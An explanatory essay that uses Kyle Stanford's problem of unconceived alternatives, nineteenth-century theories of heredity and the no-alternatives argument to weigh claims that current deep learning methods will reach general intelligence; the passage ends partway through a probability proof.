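# Unconceived Alternatives and Confidence That Today's Deep Learning Reaches General Intelligence

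## The claim that today's methods are enough, and the argument from the lack of rivals

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Many AI researchers and company leaders expect deep learning, the technique behind today's chatbots and coding agents, to reach AGI without another big change of method. Their direct argument is that the systems keep getting better. They also argue indirectly that no other approach comes close, so if anything is going to work, deep learning will.

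Philosophers of science call this kind of reasoning eliminative inference, which means accepting a hypothesis because one has ruled out every rival one considered. Mechanics find faults this way, and it works well when their list of possible faults is complete. It works badly when the right answer is an unconceived alternative, a serious rival that fits the available evidence but that nobody has thought of yet. The philosopher Kyle Stanford has argued that the history of science is full of such alternatives.

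The question matters in practice for alignment, which *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) describes as designing systems that share their designers' values or, more ambitiously, that benefit humanity. Alignment researchers do much of their work on existing models, and part of that work may not carry over if the first AGI is a different kind of machine.

Definitions of AGI also differ. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, defines it as a system that performs most economically valuable work at or above human level. In some surveys, the standard is a machine that can carry out most professions as well as a typical human. Some forecasters require a system that matches the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is much harder. Someone can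 consistently believe that today's methods will meet the lower standards but not the highest one.

### How developers build today's systems

Deep learning trains a neural network, which consists of layers of simple connected units that loosely resemble neurons. Each connection has a strength, called a weight. When the network gets an example wrong, the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Over a huge number of examples, the layers learn to detect patterns that nobody programmed. Most leading systems use a design called the transformer, whose "attention" mechanism gives more influence to the parts of the input that matter most for interpreting the rest.

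Development then goes in stages, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of over 100 experts, describes. In pretraining, the network learns to predict text and other data across billions or trillions of examples. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and produces a large language model (LLM) with broad knowledge but little training in how to use it. In further training, developers show the model worked examples, reward answers that people prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF), and reward answers that a program can check, such as working code. Finally, the model gets computing time to reason before it answers. It writes out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", having learned in training which steps tend to lead to good answers.

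The present paradigm consists of large neural networks, mostly transformers, that are pretrained on vast data, trained further by feedback and reinforcement learning, and given computation to reason before answering. Scaling is a narrower term for improving a model by using more computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable weights) without changing the basic method. The distinction matters more now because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from further training and from computation at the time of use, while earlier gains came largely from bigger models and pretraining runs.

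### Four claims inside one sentence

"Deep learning will reach AGI" can mean at least four things:

- The sufficiency claim: the present paradigm can reach AGI.
- The first-arrival claim: developers will in fact build the first AGI within the present paradigm.
- The only-route claim: nothing else could work.
- The resemblance claim: the first AGI will be enough like today's models for today's alignment methods to apply to it.

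The first-arrival claim entails the sufficiency claim, because a paradigm that produces the first AGI can produce one. But present methods might be able to produce AGI at a cost of trillions of dollars and still not produce the first one, because a cheaper method gets there sooner. So nobody should be more confident of first arrival than of sufficiency, and most people should be less confident of it. Suppose someone gives sufficiency a probability of 80% and thinks a sufficient paradigm would have a 75% chance of arriving first. They should then give first arrival a probability of 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%.

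The resemblance claim is looser than the first-arrival claim. An AGI from within the present paradigm might reason in a form that no person can read. A safety method that relies on reading the chain of thought would then fail, even though the first-arrival claim was true. Conversely, an AGI from outside the paradigm might keep enough of today's features for some safety methods to still work.

Public statements tend to be about whether today's methods are enough to reach AGI. In 2022 the DeepMind executive Nando de Freitas announced that it was "all about scale now", which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic, took to mean that AI needed more data and bigger servers but no paradigm shift. DeepMind researchers were more careful that year. They expected scaling to yield an agent that is capable at many tasks and quick to learn more, which falls short of AGI on most definitions.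 *Position* (2026) quotes their passage while arguing for systems of agents over a single ever-larger model. By January 2025 Sam Altman of OpenAI was confident that his company knew how to build AGI, as *The Case for AGI by 2030* recounts. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) has the boldest wording of the claim, though it doubts it. It describes the strong form of the scaling hypothesis as the view that the structure of general intelligence lies latent in the statistical regularities of large and diverse datasets, and that a big enough model will extract it. Predicting that the first AGI will be built with today's methods takes a further step beyond claiming that they are enough.

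### The eliminative argument, premise by premise

Few people write the eliminative argument out. Written out, it goes roughly like this:

1. Some method can produce general intelligence.
2. Every rival method that anyone has tried has failed or lags far behind.
3. Nobody knows of a barrier that would stop present methods from improving with scale.
4. So scaling present methods will reach AGI.

Hardly anyone in the debate disputes that some method can produce general intelligence. Even TsviBT (2023), who gave AGI only a 3–10% chance of arriving within ten or fifteen years in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, grants that evolution made general intelligence and that building it is therefore somehow feasible. By itself this supports none of the four claims, and it counts against the only-route claim, since evolution did not work by pretraining a transformer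 on internet data. People draw opposite conclusions from evolution's success about how hard the problem is. Max H, a commenter on that post, argued that evolution is a very dumb search process, so there can only be so many hard obstacles in the way. TsviBT, in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 debate with the alignment researcher Abram Demski, thinks evolution's search was extremely rich and found a stock of algorithmic ideas that humans mostly lack.

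The premise that rivals have failed bears most directly on which method will reach general intelligence first, because a method that lags badly today is less likely to do so. The record of the older rivals is clear enough. Nguyen describes symbolic AI, which manipulated explicit representations by formal rules, as brittle outside carefully constrained settings, and notes that bigger models in classical statistical learning tended to overfit, meaning that they fitted their training examples too closely and did worse on new ones. The lag of newer rivals is harder to interpret, because developers invest in methods that already produce results. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026), expects the leading companies not to risk pursuing new paradigms while scaling LLMs still produces results. If he is right, lack of investment explains some of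 the lag. The only-route claim would require showing that rivals couldn't work, and a lag of any size doesn't show that.

The no-barrier premise carries the weight for sufficiency. Its best evidence is the scaling laws, regularities that researchers have measured over several orders of magnitude. In the simplest form, a model's prediction error $L$ falls with computing power $C$ as

$$L \propto C^{-\alpha},$$

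where $\alpha$ is a small positive number. Each doubling of computing power then multiplies the error by the same factor, $2^{-\alpha}$, wherever one starts. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) is cautiously on this side: parts of the paradigm seem to be nearing their limits, but a few more orders of magnitude of effective computing power look possible in principle over the coming years. The catch is that the law describes prediction error. Sarma and colleagues call the relation between measurable quantities like this one and general intelligence unclear.

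People who work with the models often hold the premise in a more intuitive form. Raemon, another commenter under TsviBT's post, looked at what LLMs already do and couldn't see anything missing that lots of varied training and supporting software wouldn't eventually supply. That is a reasonable impression, but it describes only what one person can see. During the debate between Tsvi and Demski, an attendee called Mateusz compared the argument to whack-a-mole. The sceptic names a shortcoming of LLMs, the optimist names a fix, and after enough rounds one should expect there to be shortcomings that nobody has articulated. Demski replied that capability researchers get unlimited retries, so they can keep fixing shortcomings until none are left. That seems a good reply to "AGI is centuries away", but it gives much less support to the claim that today's methods are enough, because after enough fixes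 the system may no longer be an LLM.

The conclusion doesn't follow even if all three premises are true. Even if some method works and no known rival does, one can conclude that present methods work only by assuming that the known methods include one that works, and none of the premises establishes that. Knowing of no barrier to present methods doesn't help, since there may be one anyway. (Allen Newell and Herbert Simon relied on the same unstated assumption in 1976 in arguing for symbolic AI.) Tsvi finds a similar gap in the more common inductive argument that AI systems keep mastering new tasks and so will soon master truly novel ones. He asks what justifies that induction and complains that he seldom gets an answer.

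### Rival routes and rival explanations

"There is no rival" is ambiguous, which somewhat weakens the argument. One kind of rival is a rival route, a different way of building AGI. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has proposed one, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture. In Sarma and colleagues' summary, LeCun thinks LLMs that generate text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time cannot reach human-level intelligence, because they lack a model of the world, grounding in the senses and the ability to plan. His system would learn abstract representations of the world by observing it.

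A rival explanation is a different account of why present methods have succeeded so far. TsviBT offers the search engine as a comparison. A few keystrokes can bring up an excellent poem because a poet wrote it and the computer found it. Someone who overlooked the poet might think that computers had suddenly learned to write poetry. LLMs obviously do more than retrieve, but part of their progress might still come from absorbing more and more of what people have already worked out, rather than from acquiring whatever allowed people to work it out.

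This problem is common in science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates it with violent video games. If children who play them are more aggressive, the games may cause the aggression, aggressive children may seek out the games, or something else, such as bullying, may cause both. The correlation alone can't show which explanation is right. Rising test scores alone likewise can't show whether the models are acquiring general intelligence or absorbing the human record. Both explanations fit the scores so far, but they lead to different predictions about what happens when the record runs out.

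In the debate, Demski roughly compared models to students, from GPT-1 writing like an elementary-school pupil in 2018 to Claude 3 Opus performing like a graduate student in 2024, and argued that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped right around human level. Tsvi offered a rival explanation, that the training data come mostly from humans, so a stall near human level would be no coincidence. Demski accepted that this defeated the argument as he had written it. His better reply was that each change in training has raised the limit. Pretraining alone can at best match what people produce in quantity. RLHF raises the limit to what people can recognise as good, and rewards from automatic checking raise it past human judgement wherever a program can grade the answer. This reply is strong, but it narrows the rival explanation without ruling it out. If the rival is right, models should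 excel at checkable tasks and lag where nobody can write the checker. Tsvi has named some things he would expect AI not to manage soon: coming up with many mathematical concepts as interesting as those of human mathematicians, doing insightful science on its own, and matching current LLMs with 300 times less training data.

The two kinds of rival threaten different claims. LeCun's architecture could reach AGI first even if LLMs are also capable of it, so a promising rival route mostly weakens the claims that LLMs will get there first or are the only route. A good rival explanation weakens the claim that today's methods are enough, even if nobody ever builds anything better. The philosopher Philip Kitcher, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, tells people who worry about unknown theories to produce a rival explanation before he considers whether it is serious. Somebody has produced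 one for deep learning, and showing that rival routes are weak does not answer it.

### How big a change counts as a new paradigm

Nguyen divides the history of AI into three paradigms: symbolic AI, classical statistical learning and deep learning. By that division, replacing the transformer would not be a change of paradigm. Alexander, writing at Astral Codex Ten, makes finer distinctions. He treats the landmark discoveries behind LLMs as an evolutionary tree and asks how recent a common ancestor AGI and LLMs will share. The dates and landmarks in the table are his. The last column, added here, lists what a machine would inherit if its line of development split off just after each landmark.

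| Landmark | Date | What an AGI that split off here would share with today's LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 1950s | Connected units with adjustable strengths, and little else |
| Multi-layer perceptron | 1967 | Layers of such units |
| Modern deep learning | 2010 | Many-layered networks trained on large datasets |
| Transformer, LLM | 2017 | The architecture, and pretraining on text |
| RLHF, chatbots | 2022 | Training on human feedback as well |
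| Chain of thought, test-time compute | 2024 | Nearly everything |

Alexander reads LeCun as saying that the first AGIs may branch off after 2010 but before 2017, so they would still use deep learning but would not be LLMs. Marcus expects a combination of deep learning with something else, which is harder to place on a tree. Both would count as paradigm shifts for the first-arrival claim, because the first AGI would not belong to the present paradigm. But they would disrupt alignment research to different degrees. An alignment method that needs only a trained neural network might survive LeCun's shift, while one that needs a readable chain of thought might not.

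Alexander thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the human brain is one and is generally intelligent. This is suggestive, but "neural network" covers two different things here, since artificial networks resemble brains only loosely. The brain's example shows that some network with some learning process is enough for general intelligence, but not that adjusting weights to reduce prediction error on human text is such a process.

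The claim that today's methods are enough also needs a fixed definition of "today's methods." Demski points out that the companies have already pivoted twice, to chat training in 2022 and to reasoning models in 2024, and he rightly takes this as a sign that they can innovate when old methods bring diminishing returns. But in 2021 a strict believer in pure scaling might have called both pivots departures, and today both count as current methods. If the definition expands to include every addition that succeeds, the claim can never turn out false, and it stops being informative.

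### The two positions on sufficiency

Sarma and colleagues describe two camps in the dispute over whether today's methods are enough to reach AGI, which they call arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting. Language models drafted most of their review's text, under human direction and checking.

Supporters of the "continuation and sufficiency" position start from the record of the scaling laws and see no principled reason for them to fail at any particular scale. They argue that synthetic data and better training can make up for a shortage of human text, and that the breadth of what large models can do suggests the models are learning something general. In their view, the current programme would reach AGI at sufficient scale, with tools, retrieval and chain-of-thought reasoning added. They also welcome incremental improvements to the architecture.

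The "plateau and insufficiency" position covers a wider range of people, who agree that current approaches have limits that scale alone won't overcome. The more moderate expect targeted innovations, such as LeCun's architecture or a better integration of symbolic reasoning with neural networks, to close the gap. The stronger critics argue that the models lack fundamental capacities such as causal reasoning, and that fluent language isn't understanding. They can also cite an estimate that language models will use up the available stock of high-quality public human text between 2026 and 2032.

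The review states explicitly that each label combines two separate questions, whether the current trajectory will continue and whether it leads to AGI. Someone can expect prediction error to keep falling smoothly for years and still doubt that this will lead to AGI. Most of the interesting disagreement concerns this combination of views, which neither label describes.

The strongest version of the insufficiency claim is that current systems can't reach AGI and also can't invent the architecture that would, so human researchers have to make the conceptual leap. Demski's fallback position in his debate with Tsvi is nearly the opposite. He says LLMs may keep some basic limitations but still become good enough at AI research to take over from human researchers and find the remaining fixes themselves. If that happened, AGI could come soon and the first-arrival claim could still be false, because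 the AGI could rely on new methods that today's methods had helped create.

For evidence, Sarma and colleagues would look at training runs costing $10 billion or more, particularly at whether the resulting models do well on genuinely novel tasks, causal inference and long problems with many steps. Robust gains on these tasks would support the view that today's methods are enough, while brittle performance despite a massive increase in computing power would support the view that they are not. Either result would be better evidence of what present methods can do than of which method will reach general intelligence first.

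## Why rivals nobody has thought of weaken arguments by elimination

The eliminative argument for deep learning assumes, without proof, that the known methods include one that works. Scholars have worried for centuries that such lists of candidates may be incomplete. Thomas Aquinas noted in the thirteenth century that a model could fit the motions of the stars and still be wrong, because another account nobody yet understood might also fit them. John Stuart Mill, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, thought there were probably a thousand equally possible hypotheses that our minds are "unfitted to conceive".

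### From Duhem to the "bad lot"

The French physicist Pierre Duhem gave the worry its modern form in the early twentieth century, using an experiment on light. Light should travel faster in water than in air if it is a stream of fast particles, and slower in water if it is a wave in a medium. Léon Foucault built an apparatus to test this and found that light travelled faster in air.

Duhem gave two reasons why the experiment didn't prove that light is a wave. First, the particle theorists had needed many other assumptions to derive their prediction, so the mistake could lie in any of them. Second, even if the experiment had refuted the particle hypothesis itself, light might be something other than a particle or a wave. Two competing hypotheses in physics usually leave room for a third, unlike two contradictory theorems in geometry. Duhem turned out to be right about light, which in quantum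 physics fits neither of the nineteenth-century pictures.

There is a cheap way to produce unlimited rivals. If a curve $f(x)$ passes through the data points at $x_1, \dots, x_n$, then so does

$$f(x) + c\,(x-x_1)(x-x_2)\cdots(x-x_n)$$

for every number $c$, because the added term is zero at each data point. But scientists rarely choose theories by fitting curves, and hardly any of these rivals would deserve a minute of their time. The worry matters only if the missing rivals are serious ones.

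In 1981 the philosopher Lawrence Sklar published a paper titled "Do Unborn Hypotheses Have Rights?" He was considering theories that make different predictions but that the evidence so far supports about equally well. Philosophers call this transient underdetermination, because later evidence may decide between the theories. Sklar assumed that scientists had yet to think of vast numbers of respectable hypotheses.

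Bas van Fraassen made a similar point in 1989 about inference to the best explanation. In *Presume It Not*, Novick and Scholl break this reasoning into steps. Scientists develop some hypotheses, rank them by how well they explain the evidence, and infer that the top one is probably true. If the true hypothesis was never in the set, even scientists who rank perfectly will pick the best of a bad lot.

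Suppose a scientist gives three known theories a probability of 30% each and keeps 10% for a theory nobody has thought of. New evidence rules out two of the three and fits the remaining theory and the unknown one equally well. The remaining theory's probability rises to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 75%, and the unknown theory's rises to 25%. With the same evidence, a scientist who had reserved nothing for an unknown theory would give the remaining theory a probability of 100%, which could be 25 percentage points too high.

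### Stanford's condition and his new induction

Van Fraassen raised the bad lot as a possibility. Kyle Stanford, in his book *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), tried to show that it keeps happening. He thinks we can trust an eliminative inference only when scientists can be reasonably sure they considered all the likely, plausible or reasonable alternatives before eliminating all but one. He doesn't ask them to rule out evil demons or simulated worlds. He agrees that the bare possibility of a rival is no reason for doubt, but he thinks history supplies one.

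Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*, lays out Stanford's "new induction" roughly as follows:

1. Past scientists typically failed to conceive of serious alternatives to their favourite successful theories.
2. So present scientists probably fail to conceive of such alternatives too.
3. So nobody should believe today's best theories insofar as they rest on elimination.

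An older argument, the pessimistic induction, infers from the falsity of many successful past theories that today's theories will turn out to be false too. Stanford generalises instead from theorists' limited ability to think of alternatives. Someone can resist the pessimistic induction by arguing that today's theories are better tested than the old ones, but to resist Stanford's induction they would have to argue that today's theorists are better at thinking of alternatives. Peter Lipton once defended current theories by comparing science to natural selection, which weeds out the unfit. Magnus points out that selection can work only on variants that have arisen, and theories arise only when somebody imagines them.

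Stanford's argument also requires that the missed alternative was credible at the time. He claims that the evidence scientists had when they accepted the earlier theory typically supported the later one about as well. The encyclopedia entry cites the successive theories of mechanics, from Aristotle through Descartes and Newton to the present, as an example. Stanford (2006), in *Darwin's Pangenesis and the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, calls these repeated failures to think of alternatives the most substantial threat to scientific realism, the view that our best theories are at least probably or approximately true.

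### Darwin, Galton and Weismann on heredity

Stanford took his main cases from nineteenth-century biology because he expected the problem to be harder to find there than in theoretical physics. He also wanted to study scientists who shared basic assumptions with modern biologists, such as the rejection of a special life force.

Charles Darwin proposed a theory of heredity, pangenesis, in which every cell of the body throws off tiny particles, "gemmules", that multiply, circulate, and collect in the reproductive cells. The gemmules pass to the offspring in a dormant state and direct its growth when they become active. Darwin could explain a lot with this one mechanism. In his account, children resemble their parents because they receive their parents' gemmules, some animals regrow lost limbs because gemmules gather at the wound, and a grandparent's trait can reappear because gemmules may stay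 dormant for generations. He could also explain how offspring inherit characteristics that a parent acquired during life, which he believed happened.

Darwin assumed throughout that the parent's features cause the child's features. On that view, a child has her mother's nose because the mother's nose sent out gemmules. He failed to conceive that both noses might have a common cause in hereditary material that the mother had inherited and passed on. This would explain the resemblance just as well. Novick and Scholl add that Darwin didn't recognise this as a serious contender even when his cousin Francis Galton presented such a theory. Darwin called pangenesis provisional in public, but in 1868 he privately told the botanist Joseph Hooker that if it was now stillborn, it would reappear some day, "begotten by some other father".

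Galton had tested pangenesis on rabbits. He transfused blood between rabbits of different colours and bred from them, expecting any gemmules in the donor's blood to affect the colour of the offspring's coats, but they didn't. Darwin replied that he had never said the gemmules travelled in the blood. Duhem had this kind of escape in mind when he said a failed prediction doesn't show which assumption is at fault.

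Galton called the hereditary units in the fertilised egg the "stirp". Some of these units developed into the body, and the rest supplied the next generation. As Ruhmkorff (2011) summarises Stanford's account in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, Galton had therefore conceived of the common cause that Darwin missed, but he missed two other possibilities. He assumed that an active unit expresses itself automatically, and did not consider that its expression might depend on its relations to other units. He also assumed that the hereditary material itself turns into the organs, whereas in modern genetics it works more like a recipe, guiding how the organs form without becoming them.

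August Weismann published his fullest account of heredity, *The Germ-Plasm*, in German in 1892. Zou, in an article on the book, dates the English translation to 1893. Weismann held that parents pass on only the hereditary material in their sperm and egg cells, which he called germ-plasm, so changes to the rest of the body cannot be inherited. He had better evidence than Darwin, including new microscope work on the cell nucleus and chromosomes. But he had to explain how a single egg gives rise to muscle, nerve and skin, and he proposed that the germ-plasm breaks up as the body develops, until each kind of cell holds only the elements it needs.

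Weismann thought that development uses up the germ-plasm. It did not occur to him that a muscle cell and a nerve cell might both keep a full copy of the hereditary information and use different parts of it. Biologists now call this mechanism gene regulation, and Muntean (2022), in *Thinning the Jungle of "Unconceived Alternatives"*, says all three men overlooked it. He adds that, arguably, the data available to Weismann already supported the modern view, while the data that led biologists to reject Weismann's theory came only in the 1920s.

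### Do past failures show that rivals remain?

Ruhmkorff grants, for the sake of argument, that individual scientists are bad at spotting serious rivals. But he denies that this shows any rivals remain undiscovered, just as people being bad at detecting tigers doesn't show that there are probably tigers nearby.

Stanford needs his historical cases to fill this gap, and Ruhmkorff thinks they can't, because biologists later replaced every theory in the sample. Stanford could hardly have included current theories. He can't name an unconceived rival to one, since naming it would mean conceiving of it, and if his opponents counted current theories as cases where no rival remains, they would be assuming the point in dispute. But this means the sample could contain only failures. Its theories also concern the same phenomena, so at most one can be right, and Ruhmkorff argues that this reduces the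 effective sample size to one.

Suppose there were only four serious theories of heredity, and biologists thought of them one at a time and reached the right one last. The record would show three failures in a row. Now suppose there were four thousand, and modern genetics was just the latest wrong one. The record so far would look the same. In the first case, the three failures would be reassuring, because biologists would have already tried all the wrong theories.

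Stanford could reply that his sample might have come out differently, because a historian who picks an old theory sometimes picks one that scientists still accept. Ruhmkorff answers that the argument then depends on how often past theories proved false, which turns the new induction back into the pessimistic one. Stanford himself replies that the space of serious theories seems vague and unbounded, so no finite search could exhaust it. That may be true, but three episodes from one field can't establish it.

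Ruhmkorff seems right that the heredity cases don't make an unknown rival probable. He is also careful about how little this gives the other side. Someone who moves from "the other theories failed" to full belief in the survivor still needs a reason to think that no serious rival is missing, and he says that defenders of realism have not provided one. He compares the situation to choosing an investment manager. If she runs a thousand portfolios and 999 of them succeed, a client can trust her without knowing which one will fail. In science nobody knows the corresponding rate. (Other critics hold that communities search better than individuals do, while Stanford argued in 2015 that modern scientific communities are worse than their predecessors at producing fundamentally new ideas.)

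Because the rate is unknown, anyone weighing an argument by elimination can sensibly keep some probability for a rival nobody has thought of, though we can't work out how much from the heredity cases.

### Which beliefs the argument reaches

Magnus thinks Stanford sometimes overreaches by suggesting that the argument threatens nearly all fundamental science. He defends a narrower version, which applies only where scientists rely on elimination and lack good reason to think their list is complete. A detective who knows that one of five people in a secluded manor committed the murder can safely conclude that the fifth is guilty after clearing the other four. Many scientific claims also don't depend on elimination. Astronomers observed during eclipses that the sun's gravity bends starlight, and the sun is a typical star, so they can infer that other stars bend light too.

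He also doubts that old evidence usually supported the later theory as strongly as it supported the earlier one. In 1785, every object physicists had measured moved so slowly that Newtonian mechanics and special relativity would have given practically the same predictions. But by the standards of the time, relativity would have been a sceptical fantasy that physicists could reasonably have set aside. Although this defends their rationality, it is less reassuring to someone who wants to know whether a theory will last, because those physicists would still have been wrong.

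In *Conceiving the Inconceivable*, Buonocore, Margoni and Pero (2023) distinguish alternatives that scientists could have conceived at the time from those they could not have conceived with their background knowledge. To develop relativity, Einstein needed the idea that many frames of reference are equally good, which physicists worked out only in the 1880s. He also needed an experiment on the speed of light in moving water and a philosophical view of concepts that he took partly from Hume and Mach. Newton's contemporaries had none of these, so it seems unfair to say that they failed to think of relativity. The paper therefore proposes restricting Stanford's argument to periods when a theory was conceivable but nobody had conceived it.

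The restriction makes sense for deciding whether to blame the scientists, but it hardly helps in deciding whether the list is complete. A theory that nobody can conceive yet is just as absent from the list as one that somebody carelessly missed. The inconceivable theory may even be more worrying, because scientists won't find it by working harder with the same concepts.

Magnus also gives a reason to expect incomplete lists that doesn't depend on Stanford's sample. Following Thomas Kuhn, he argues that a successful scientific community works within shared assumptions and extends them in detail. Its members would get little done if they first surveyed every possible framework, so they usually adopt a new one that is good enough to work with and leave the others unexplored. If this is right, missed alternatives are a normal by-product of productive research, though this doesn't show that any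 particular field has missed one.

Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don't know can't hurt you*, accepts that scientists routinely fail to think of later theories, but argues that realists can accept this and remain realists. He calls the argument a "novel red herring" because realists already needed an answer to the pessimistic induction, and the same answer works here. His answer is to believe only certain parts of a theory. Physicists from J. J. Thomson to Niels Bohr had very different theories of the electron, but all believed it had negative charge, and that belief survived each change of theory.

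Stanford calls this sort of victory pyrrhic if scientists can identify the surviving parts only afterwards. Chakravartty replies that they can often tell in advance, by asking which properties they know well enough to manipulate systematically. That test is plausible, and a similar one would work for deep learning. Engineers can vary the size of a network or its training data and measure the effect, and those measurements would stay true of those networks even if AGI came from something else. But if another approach produced AGI first, the forecast that the first AGI will belong to the present paradigm would be false, and no well-tested part of it would survive.

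### How biologists guarded against the problem

Novick and Scholl give a different account of pangenesis, in which Darwin may have been convinced but most of his colleagues, including supporters of his theory of evolution, were not. George Henry Lewes granted that pangenesis surpassed all earlier attempts to group the facts of heredity, but complained that it was hypothetical throughout. The Italian botanist Federico Delpino objected that nobody had shown that gemmules existed, that they were drawn to the right places, or that they could multiply by division.

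These critics applied an old standard called the *vera causa*, or true cause. It requires a scientist who invokes a cause to show that it exists and can produce the effect, using evidence other than how much it would explain. The scientist must then determine whether it was responsible in a given case. Novick and Scholl agree with Stanford that inference to the best explanation is unreliable, but they think good biologists have long known this and have avoided depending on such inferences.

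Their best example is the work of Calvin Bridges on fruit flies in the 1910s. Geneticists suspected that chromosomes carry hereditary traits, and the idea already explained a great deal, but Thomas Hunt Morgan, who led the research group, held back from accepting it. Bridges then studied a rare accident in which a female's two X chromosomes fail to separate, so that some of her eggs receive both and others receive none. Offspring that got both X chromosomes from the mother and none from the father showed all of the mother's sex-linked traits and none of the father's. Offspring that got their only X from the father showed the reverse. The eggs came from the same parents and differed only in that chromosome, so Bridges had a natural experiment. He could also see the unusual chromosomes under a microscope.

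The standard doesn't eliminate unknown rivals. In 1944 Oswald Avery's group reported that DNA extracted from one strain of bacteria could produce a heritable change in another. Sceptics suspected that a trace of protein was responsible. The group showed that an enzyme that destroys DNA also stopped the effect, and later extracts with no more than 0.02% protein still worked. A critic still suggested that the DNA might only be protecting the true hereditary protein. But by then the remaining alternatives were narrow, and biologists knew what kind of experiment would test them. The experiments also established only that DNA can produce some inherited effects. They left open whether anything else does too, and recent work on epigenetic marks (chemical changes that affect how genes act) suggests that something does.

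Novick and Scholl's distinction is useful for deep learning because the sufficiency claim is about competence. Developers have shown directly that trained networks can write working software, so nobody needs to eliminate rivals to believe it. Showing the same for AGI would require building it. Until then, people must extrapolate from what present systems do, and they rely on elimination whenever they dismiss other explanations of the trend. The more an argument rests on demonstrated abilities close to AGI, the less Stanford's problem affects it.

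In an article published online in 2025, in a journal issue dated 2022, Muntean proposes another way to narrow the range of unknown rivals. If scientists expect two theories to unify, then an alternative to one must also be consistent with the evidence for the other. That requirement can exclude alternatives nobody has formulated. It should work best in a field with well-confirmed neighbours, as when a theory in chemistry has to agree with physics. The constraint looks weak for general intelligence, because there is no established theory of intelligence that a new method could contradict.

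### What unknown rivals do to the claims about deep learning

Stanford wrote about theories, and theories of the same thing exclude one another. If every cell keeps its full set of hereditary information, Weismann was wrong to think that the set breaks up. Methods don't exclude one another this way. A new method might reach general intelligence sooner than deep learning, but it wouldn't stop deep learning from reaching it.

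So an unknown rival route to AGI, like a known one such as LeCun's, is compatible with the sufficiency claim but makes the first-arrival claim less likely. If the rival route works, the only-route claim is false. The resemblance claim also becomes less likely the more a machine built that way would differ from today's models.

An unknown rival explanation of deep learning's success is more damaging than a missing route, because it weakens both the sufficiency claim and the first-arrival claim. Stanford's heredity cases are also better evidence for this danger, because Darwin, Galton and Weismann could all explain the facts they had but hadn't thought of a different explanation for the same facts.

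In the earlier illustration, the sufficiency claim had an 80% probability and a sufficient paradigm had a 75% chance of arriving first, for an overall probability of 60%. If considering unknown routes lowers the 75% to 60%, the overall probability falls to 0.8 × 0.6 = 48%, while sufficiency stays at 80%. If considering unknown explanations instead lowers sufficiency to 60%, the overall probability falls to 0.6 × 0.75 = 45%. Someone who takes both seriously should make both changes, which gives 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%.

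## When failing to find a rival counts as evidence

Unknown rivals are a bigger worry when nobody has looked for them. If capable people have searched for years and found none, their failure seems to be some reason to trust the existing theory. Philosophers call this the no-alternatives argument. It became controversial in physics because supporters of string theory, a candidate for a single theory of all the forces, used it to defend string theory when nobody could yet test it.

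In *The No Alternatives Argument*, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) turned the argument into a probability model and proved that, under five assumptions, a failed search for alternatives makes the theory more probable. The proof doesn't establish how much more probable, and some of the assumptions fail for deep learning.

### The model and its five assumptions

Take a theory H that solves some scientific problem. The model has four variables:

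- $T$: H is empirically adequate, meaning that it agrees with all past and future observations.
- $F$: scientists have not yet found an alternative to H that meets the same requirements.
- $Y$: the number of such alternatives that exist, whether or not anyone has thought of them.
- $D$: how difficult it is to find one, given the problem, the scientists' cleverness and their resources.

String theory makes no predictions about whether physicists will think of a competitor, so $F$ can't support $T$ in the way a successful experiment would. Instead, $F$ and $T$ are connected through $Y$. Dardashti and Hartmann, in *Assessing Scientific Theories*, illustrate this kind of connection with yellow fingers, which are evidence of heart disease without causing it, because smoking causes both. Similarly, a shortage of alternatives would explain why nobody has found one, and would also make $H$ more likely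 to be right.

A shortage of rival theories makes H more likely to be right because scientists have no perfectly reliable way to pick the right theory when several fit the data. If they have thought of only one theory and six fit, theirs could easily be wrong, but if theirs is the only one that fits and some theory is right, then theirs is right.

Write $y_k$ for the probability that there are exactly $k$ alternatives, and $d_j$ for the probability that the difficulty has level $j$. Let $t_k = P(T \mid Y=k)$ be the probability that H is adequate given $k$ alternatives, and let $f_{kj} = P(F \mid Y=k, D=j)$ be the probability that the search fails given $k$ alternatives and difficulty $j$. The assumptions are:

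- **A1.** $T \perp F \mid Y$. For anyone who already knows how many alternatives exist, the failed search adds nothing about whether H is adequate.
- **A2.** $D \perp Y$. The difficulty of the search is independent of the number of alternatives.
- **A3.** $f_{kj}$ never rises with $k$ and never falls with $j$. Extra alternatives don't make a failed search more likely, and extra difficulty doesn't make it less likely.
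- **A4.** $t_k$ never rises with $k$. Extra alternatives don't make H more likely to be adequate.
- **A5.** For at least one pair of numbers $i < k$, both have some probability ($y_i y_k > 0$), the search is more likely to fail with $i$ alternatives than with $k$ at some level of difficulty ($f_{ij} > f_{kj}$), and H is more likely to be adequate with $i$ than with $k$ ($t_i > t_k$).

The theorem is that, given these assumptions,

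$$P(T \mid F) > P(T).$$

To prove it, Dawid and his co-authors rearrange the difference between $P(T,F)$ and $P(T)P(F)$, which is positive exactly when $F$ makes $T$ more probable:

$$P(T,F) - P(T)P(F) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j}\sum_{i}\sum_{k} d_j\, y_i\, y_k\,(t_i - t_k)(f_{ij} - f_{kj}).$$

Each term compares a world with $i$ alternatives to a world with $k$. By A3 and A4, H is at least as probable in the world with fewer alternatives, and a failed search is at least as likely there. So the two brackets never have opposite signs, and no term is negative. A5 guarantees that at least one term is positive.

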